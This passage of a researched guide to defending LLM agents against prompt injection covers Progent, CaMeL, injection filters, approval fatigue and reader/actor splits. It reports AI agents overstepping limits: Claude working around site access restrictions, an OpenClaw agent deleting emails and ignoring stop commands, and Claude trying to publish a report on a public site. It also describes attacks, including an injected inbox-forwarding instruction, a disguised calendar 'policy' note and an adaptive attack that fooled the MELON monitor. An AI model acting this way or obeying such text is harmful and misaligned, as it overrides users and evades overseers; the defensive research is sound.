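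Caps also limit losses from theft. If the service rejects payments above an amount c and accepts at most k payments a day, a hijacked agent can lose at most c × k a day, or 500 with a cap of 50 and ten payments. If the service caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments, the total loss has no limit.

A counter counts useful and harmful steps alike, and a single call may be enough to delete a database. Low limits also stop long tasks partway, which can leave a user with a booked flight and no hotel.

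### Progent: rules checked at every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines tool lists with argument limits and enforces them between an agent and its tools. A developer can build Progent into the runtime with a few lines of code, or a user can route the agent's model and MCP connections through Progent's server without changing the agent's code. Either way, installing Progent adds a component, and after that the operator controls the agent by changing rules.

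A rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. In the main example, a user asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A few steps into the task, the policy amounts to this:

```
allow search_emails   if sender is alice@gmail.com
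                      and subject is "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails     if recent = 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  if to = alice
```

When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks that tool's forbid rules, then its allow rules. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule's conditions hold, it blocks the call.

One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so by calling the send_email tool. No rule covers that tool, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary to Slack as the user wanted. The check is deterministic because it doesn't use a language model.

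Writing a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes it. The model drafts the first version from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before any untrusted text arrives, and can propose updates as the task proceeds. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts Slack messages to that name. The model doesn't see the tool's result when deciding whether an update is needed, but it does read the result when drafting the update, and an attacker may have written part of that result.

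Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and P′ the proposed replacement. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but never grow, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their tests, 6% of updates were expansions. An organisation can also set a fixed policy that Progent checks first, and no policy written for a task can permit what the fixed one forbids.

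Writing a policy for each request supplies some of the information missing from the builder's bill example. Progent's model should write a payment rule when the user asks to pay the builder, and none when the user asks only for a summary. The problem remains when the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number comes from the bill itself, because Progent checks the number against the rule but doesn't track where it came from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) identifies this gap.

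### What the tests of Progent measured

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies. On a second set of tests, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and hand-written rules brought the rate to zero.

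The AgentDojo tests also included a defence in which a model chooses the tools for each task but ignores the arguments passed to them. More attacks succeeded than with Progent, and the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks, because the defence could only allow or remove whole tools.

The 1.0% figure mostly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies, not how well monotonic confinement works. Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the policy could grow at any step. When they kept the first policy fixed for the whole task, the rate was 2.5%. Human review of every policy and expansion brought it to 0%, but that test assumed a careful reviewer who would never permit payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any malicious address.

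Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They treat such attacks as out of scope because the user asked for a hotel booking and no rule on tool calls would block one. Attacks that change only the agent's written answer are out of scope too.

An outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), objects that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when writing them. It also warns that malicious tool results may cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver detects such loosening, but this helps only if whoever handles the approval refuses it.

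### A reproduction with a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three groups (banking, Slack and office work), paired each task with every attack in its group, and ran the whole study three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presents the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step. It targets the policy writer, the only part of Progent's defence that is a language model.

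| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the 2.6% may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

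They rightly call the result one small data point, since it covers one weak model, a few tasks and a single hand-made attack template. They did not test attacks optimised by computer using the model's internals, or attacks that use only permitted tools. The office tasks add no evidence about security, because no attack on them succeeded even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the defence lowers the mean attack success rate from about 39% to about 6%. The team works at LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same general approach, though it had no part in creating Progent.

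Task completion fell much more than in the original tests, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. On the office tasks, Progent reduced completion from 56.3% to 28.5%, even though there were no successful attacks to prevent. A weaker model writing the policies is a likely explanation, but Narisetty and colleagues did not rerun the study with a stronger one. Operators should therefore measure task completion with the model that will write their policies.

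### How settings fail

Some products allow anything that no rule mentions, so an agent can use any new tool until somebody writes a rule restricting it. An operator can check for this by adding a harmless tool that appears in no rule and having the agent call it. Progent would block the call. FIDES, a system that labels data by source, is permissive in a different way. Narisetty and colleagues note that it treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

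The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also warns that an incomplete or outdated allow list may give an agent access to commands and resources beyond its intended privileges. If the system blocks everything unlisted, a missing entry breaks a task and somebody complains. Nobody complains about an old entry that should have been removed, or about an action missing from a list of forbidden or restricted ones, because neither breaks a task. Claude Code's missing approval rule for ping was an omission from a list of restricted actions.

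A system may also check permissions once, at start-up, and reuse the result. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access when it starts, and an attacker later compromises a scheduling component connected to the agent. The agent still relies on its stored authorisation, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a fresh check on each request. A tester can detect this fault by withdrawing a permission during a session and checking whether the next call fails. Progent checks every tool call against the current policy, but it doesn't control how long an outside service accepts a credential, so a token that lasts a day may work all day unless the service can revoke it.

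Restricting one channel achieves little if the agent has another channel to the same place. Limiting a web tool to ten sites adds no protection if the agent also has a shell with open network access. Progent has this weakness when it runs as a separate server, because calls to an agent's built-in tools may not pass through that server. Building Progent into the runtime prevents this but requires access to the code. Comparing logs can reveal a second channel. If the mail server logged a message that the enforcement point did not, the message took another route.

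Wrong settings may be more common than broken mechanisms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated review of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, the review found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has also added a classifier meant to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

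### Settings the agent can rewrite

In 2025 GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant in Microsoft's development tools, had the same weakness as Amp. It could change its own security-relevant settings without asking the user, so text from an attacker could lead to code running on the developer's computer. The security blog Embrace The Red reported the problem to Microsoft on 29 June 2025 (*GitHub Copilot*). Microsoft was already tracking it, and at least one other researcher had also reported it.

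Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in its August 2025 updates. The Spanish government's record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12 as vulnerable. According to HEAL Security, the fix stops agents from changing security-relevant configuration files without the user's explicit approval.

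The protection then depends on a person reading an approval request carefully. Keeping the settings where the agent cannot write protects them even if the user approves every request. Progent falls between these two approaches, letting a model tighten the rules without approval but requiring approval to loosen them.

Microsoft has since patched other flaws that let an attacker bypass a security feature in Copilot and the Visual Studio Code editor. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) covers one from November 2025, with a severity of 5.0, and a record with the same title (STAR Labs, 2026) covers one from February 2026, rated 8.8. Microsoft listed neither as exploited. A product's own permission settings are therefore less reliable when users delay installing updates.

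### Removing the capability

The bluntest setting removes a capability entirely. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both removed live internet access for parts of their own research.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and sometimes worked around access restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

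Two weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI said it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the decision to a series of incidents. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI's stated reasons were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI had gone from a short list of permitted connections in 2024 to no live access for these training runs.

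*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) describes how these models now work with a stored copy of the web. This preserves much of the function of web access because a model can still look things up. However, the model can't submit a form on a real site, send data to an outside server or read anything newer than the copy. The risk of prompt injection remains, because the stored pages may still contain injected instructions.

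Even a complete removal depends on network controls that someone could misconfigure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containment in sandboxed environments as the safeguard for the research stage. Training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

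Both companies could accept the loss because no customer was waiting for a result from the live web. An agent that books travel has to check current prices and submit real forms, so it cannot work without internet access.

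## Prompts, filters and approval requests: settings that do not enforce by themselves

When an agent has to keep a dangerous capability, the operator often uses softer restrictions: a rule in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), a filter that looks for injected instructions, or a requirement that the agent ask a person before it acts. All three can be on the same settings page as a list of permitted hosts, and each takes minutes to change. But a system prompt works only if the model follows it, a filter only if another model classifies the text correctly, and an approval request only if a person reads it properly.

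Filters and approval requests can be attached to an enforcement point. For example, the runtime can discard every page that a filter flags, or hold a tool call until somebody approves it. These controls pass the first of the five questions, because something outside the model can refuse the action. They tend to fail the second, because the filter or the person approving may be unable to tell a bad action from a good one. A rule in a prompt fails the first question because nothing outside the model enforces it.

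### An instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary. The instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent started deleting emails.

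Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" within about three minutes, but the agent kept running commands. Fortune (2026) reported that she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on. It stopped when she killed all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The incident involved no attacker, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

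In the formula given earlier for an agent's context, each step only adds text. With compaction, a step becomes C(n+1) = S(C(n)) + x(n) + r(n), where S(C(n)) is a summary of the context so far. The model computes its next output from C(n+1) alone, so an instruction missing from the summary no longer has any effect.

An approval gate in the runtime doesn't have this weakness. The runtime holds the deletion until a person approves it, and it keeps the record of approvals outside the context, where compaction cannot alter it. The gate would have had to cover the command shell, because Yue's screenshot shows the agent working through shell commands, and a gate on a dedicated mail tool would have missed the deletions. A read-only mailbox credential would have been simpler, since Yue had asked only for suggestions and the agent only needed to read her mail to make them.

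In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, give similar advice about confidential records. They would apply the user's own permissions when the agent retrieves data, so that forbidden records never enter the context, rather than rely on a prompt telling the agent to show users only what they may see.

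Newer models follow instructions more closely, but their developers still treat asking for approval as a behaviour to adjust through prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model released in November 2026, includes advice for agents that ask for approvals they don't need. It also reports that telling the model to answer without deliberating did not stop it from deliberating at medium effort and above. A rule against deleting files would also be an instruction in the prompt, so the model could fail to follow it too, with more harmful results.

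### What a filter has to decide

A typical injection filter is a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It reads each tool result and estimates how likely the text is to contain an injection, and the runtime withholds any result that scores above a threshold.

The text of an instruction often doesn't show whether it is an attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past one filter with a calendar note. It said that a new company policy required the assistant to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary tracking file, and it gave the file's number. Nothing in the wording marks this as an attack, so a filter would need information about whether the company has such a policy. A filter strict enough to block the note without that information would also block genuine office instructions.

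Some filters warn the model instead of blocking. When a probe in Claude Code flags a suspected injection, it adds a warning to the model's context, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The warning may well help, but its effect depends on how the model responds.

A detector can also score well on tests and still miss many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite one called Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On another set, it missed 69% of attacks, and it missed all of them once the attacker added a few separator tokens.

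### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of four kinds. Three changed the prompt, three trained the model on known attacks, four were filters, and two relied on a secret the attacker was not supposed to know. Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, but two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model.

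Each attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how well they worked and revised the best ones. In the search attack, one language model wrote eight candidates at a time and another rated the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the defended agent. A second method used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on its successes and failures. A third, which Nasr and colleagues tried on only one defence, used the target model's internal gradients to choose words. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

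These are the search attack's results on AgentDojo, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
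| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither made much difference to the search attack. PIGuard resisted it best, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. Training did no better. The search attack raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from a reported 2% to 96%.

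The search attack on MELON shows how an attack can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON flags it. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this scheme. When Nasr and colleagues gave it a description of MELON, it soon began adding a note that told any system summarising the text to ignore the instructions. The second run then no longer produced the same tool call, and the attack's success rate rose to 95%.

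The search attacker could see the agent's responses and, for filters, the confidence score. A stranger sending an email may see neither. The human competitors could watch the agent's tool calls, but they had less information than the search because nobody told them which defences were in place. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both groups attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed. Against versions of GPT-5, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded in any challenge, with or without a defence.

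Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most scenarios. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and likewise found that text filters add little overhead but give no robust guarantee. They also found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automatic optimisation, while defence developers still tested mainly against hand-written templates.

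### The arithmetic of repetition

The earlier calculation for a monitor that fails 1% of the time works for any success rate. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for an AI model that Anthropic released in late 2025. The security company Gray Swan ran the tests, using strong attacks from a public competition. The last column of the table below comes from a simple model explained after the table.

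| Attempts | Measured | Predicted by independence | Predicted by two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

A model that assumes independent attempts with a single success probability p fits fairly well at ten attempts but badly at a hundred. This is probably because p differs between targets, so early attempts break the easy ones and leave the harder ones for later attempts. If each attempt on target i succeeds with probability p(i), the measured success rate after n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p(i))^n over all targets. Because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, that average cannot exceed the rate calculated from the average p.

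Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. This produces the last column, which is very close to the measurements. Other mixtures would fit three numbers just as well, and a thousand attempts or a better attack might breach the resistant targets. The attempts were also related to one another. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, a published account of its safety tests, Gray Swan picked attacks that had worked on several models, and attacks based on the same idea will tend to fail together.

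The flattening is less reassuring for an operator than it looks. An average of 63% may mean that 63 of every 100 agents are almost certain to fail, and the operator doesn't know whether theirs is one of them.

Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three measured figures to tests of coding agents, but the system card lists separate coding tests. In those tests, with extended thinking (longer reasoning before the model acts) turned on, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the same model 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. So the success rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing.

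### How far newer models have come

VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment. When the same model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Three months earlier, no attack had succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking on Anthropic's computer-use test, and Anthropic had announced that it would develop stronger attacks. Part of the apparent decline in resistance may therefore come from a harder test, and the earlier attacks may have been too weak.

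Reported attack success rates dropped sharply later in 2026. In a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. TechFeed gives the single-attempt rate in the Gray Swan benchmark as 0.2% and describes the test as 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks. The new percentages can't be compared directly with the old ones, because this benchmark replaced the one used for Opus 4.5, on which Claude models had become nearly unbeatable. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

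This is real progress, and an operator who still runs a 2025 model should take it seriously. But low scores against a fixed set of attacks have misled people before. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without any defence, but their search attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

A test with no successful attacks also does not rule out failures. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models running in Claude Code with its automatic safeguards on. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 720 trials that limit is 0.4%, but ten repeats of one scenario are hardly independent. Counting the 72 scenarios instead gives about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also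 optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test measured how well attacks developed on that model transfer.

### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledged that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber noted at the time that users were accepting 93% of requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

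Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

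Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each tool call in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943, so a tired person reviewing commands after a classifier adds little protection.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and none of their own code was at risk. People may be more careful with their own machines. Anthropic also published these results to justify making auto mode the default. Still, users' own settings are consistent with these results. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, often for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks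 bypassed.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code put to them. Many of those rejections must have been about the plan's quality, not its safety, but they show that people read requests that are infrequent and involve a decision they care about. An operator can therefore let routine actions through and require approval only for a few serious ones. The runtime should generate the request and show the actual recipient, amount or command, because a description written by a hijacked model may be false. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

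### What these controls are good for

Filters prevent many incidents, but how many depends heavily on the quality of the filter. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an attacker who combined known techniques. Improved safeguards cut the attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% with Opus 4.5, and from 13.8% to 1.9% with Sonnet 4.5. An older version of the safeguards had cut it only to 7.6% and 10.8%.

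They can also judge things that are hard to write as a fixed rule. In one case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode's classifier detected the mismatch with the request. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A network rule could have blocked that site, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand and nobody needed the site for other work.

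Each block also leaves a record, which can alert a security team to an attack while it is still being blocked. But classifiers miss some attacks. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode, the classifier missed 12% of the attacks. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it still missed 7%. Those attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

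Whether a small failure rate is acceptable depends mainly on how much harm one failure can do. If an attack works 0.2% of the time, the single-attempt figure for Opus 5, and each of a thousand hostile emails is an independent attempt, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.002, or two. When the agent only sorts mail into folders, the user moves two misfiled messages back. If a single success can send the customer database to a stranger, the relevant figure is the probability of at least one success, which is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%.

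Prompts, filters and approval requests are therefore enough by themselves where one failure does little harm and someone will notice it in time to undo it. A wrongly archived email can go unnoticed for months without much harm, but a wrong price on a shop's website costs money until someone corrects it.

Operators can sometimes make an action reversible, so that these weaker controls can be enough. A mail service can keep deleted messages for thirty days in a folder that the agent has no permission to empty. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't access. Neither measure helps with a leak, because operators can't take back information that the agent has sent to an outsider.

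## Redesigns that keep untrusted text away from powerful tools

If no usable setting can stop an agent from emailing the customer database to a stranger, the developer has to change the agent's structure. Three kinds of risk commonly require this kind of change.

One kind of risk arises when untrusted text steers an action that the agent may legitimately take, as when a bill gets a banking assistant to pay a builder the user sometimes pays. Another arises when data crosses between users or tasks because they share a context or a memory. A support agent that keeps one set of notes for all its customers may repeat one customer's address to another. The remaining kind comes from a single broad credential that serves everyone. If the support agent logs in to the order database under its own name, the database can't identify which customer a query is for, so a customer who steers the agent can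 read everyone's orders.

### Splitting the reader from the actor

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) addresses the steering problem with the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The most direct way to follow this rule is to divide the agent so that the part with powerful tools doesn't read untrusted text.

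Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accountants. An undivided agent opens each file itself, so instructions in a malicious file can lead it to send other documents to an attacker. In the divided version, the runtime starts a separate model for each file. That model has no tools and may only answer yes or no when asked whether the file is an invoice. Ordinary code collects the files marked yes, and another model writes and sends the email. The attacker can now do no more than get a file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a real invoice.

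In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (March 2026), Cheng and Tsao measured how much a split of this kind helps. They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which contestants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. They extracted 22,899 distinct successful texts from 461,640 submissions. Only 649 of these (2.83%) also worked against a single OpenClaw agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They then reran those 649 against three other designs.

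| Design | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

The structured summary has named fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. In the two-agent designs, the reader can store a summary but can't send email, while the actor can send email but sees only the summary. A single agent using the structured summary did worst when the attacker wanted budget figures from the mailbox, and 28.3% of those attacks succeeded. Whatever format it writes in, a single agent still reads the attacker's words and can send email.

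The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the 649 attacks was written for this pipeline and Cheng and Tsao did not test adaptive ones. They also found injected content in 63.7% of the reader's summaries. A pattern-matching check looked for such content but let every summary through so that they could count the leaks. The actor therefore often received some of the attacker's material and did not act on it. Cheng and Tsao call the separation a hard constraint that holds whatever the model does, but this is true only of the reader, which has no send tool. Because the actor has a send tool and reads a free-text body field that an attacker can influence, part of the result depends on GPT-5 mini's own resistance to injected instructions.

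The starting rate of 100% also makes every design in the table look more effective than it is. Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because they had succeeded once against the undefended agent, and some would probably have failed on a second try. They also did not measure how many ordinary tasks the pipeline completes.

A developer can close the free-text channel by passing only fixed fields, as in the invoice example. But an actor that receives only a sender, a date and a yes-or-no flag can't write a useful reply to the email's contents.

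### Fixing the plan before reading

Another design lets untrusted text enter tool calls but doesn't let it influence which tools are called. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user asking an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before reading the calendar, the model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe, and the runtime executes only those calls. An injected instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, though it can still rewrite the body of the email.

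A stricter variant never returns tool results to the model. A customer-service agent might choose between three actions, including fetching a link to the customer's last order and pointing to the password settings, and the software shows the result directly to the customer. Because the agent never reads the results, it is immune to injections in them, but it also can't answer questions about them.

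These designs assume an honest user. Sometimes the user is the likely attacker, such as a customer trying to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. For these cases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the model turn the request into a database query, then deleting the request from the context so that the model writes its answer from the query results without the customer's persuasive text.

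A fixed plan works only if somebody can write it in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, make this precise. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's data is d. The task is data independent if a single sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d.

A fixed plan works for sending today's schedule to John Doe, because the agent makes the same two calls whatever the calendar contains. It doesn't work for "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks depend on the data like this, compared with about 44% of its banking tasks. A developer can estimate what share of requests a fixed plan couldn't handle by sorting a sample of real ones the same way.

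### A quarantined model

Many data-independent tasks still need a model to read something. For example, the steps for summarising three emails and posting the summary never change, but a fixed program can't write the summary. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern for such tasks. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. When such text needs processing, the privileged model calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, and the privileged model handles only the variable's name. Ordinary code inserts the real value when a tool runs.

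*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap that Google DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the task correctly and uses the quarantined model to find the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The agent then carries out the plan the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

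### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' system, closes this gap by recording where every value came from. Suppose the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

The privileged model sees the request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
mail = read_latest_email()
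addr = ask_quarantined("Which address is Bob's?", mail, type=Email)
send_email(to=addr, subject="Reminder", body="We meet tomorrow.")
```

A special interpreter runs the program one line at a time. After the first line, it attaches a label, which CaMeL calls a capability, to `mail`. The label records where the email came from and who may read it. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns a value, which must have the form of an email address. The interpreter labels `addr` as derived from `mail`, so the address is as untrusted as the email.

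Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks the send tool's rule, which allows messages only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is already trusted under the user's policy, the message goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can prompt the user to approve that address.

An attacker's email could contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox. This would have no effect, because no line of the program forwards anything and the model that writes programs never receives the email. The email could instead give a false address for Bob. That would change `addr`, but `addr` would still be labeled untrusted, so the check on the send tool would catch it. The guarantee weakens if the user approves the false address without looking at it.

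The split also improves privacy. The provider of the privileged model never receives the user's mail, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's machine.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. An earlier version of their paper gave 67%, which Tallam and Miller (2025) quote in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. The extra model calls and longer prompts also make CaMeL slower and more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

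*SecureClaw* (June 2026), a study of a rival system, found a much larger loss of function. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The study ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, which may explain some of the failures. Still, the range from 30% to 77% on the same set of tasks suggests that a team can't rely on the published figure to predict results with its own model and policies.

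Somebody also has to write and maintain a rule for every tool. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies.

### What still leaks

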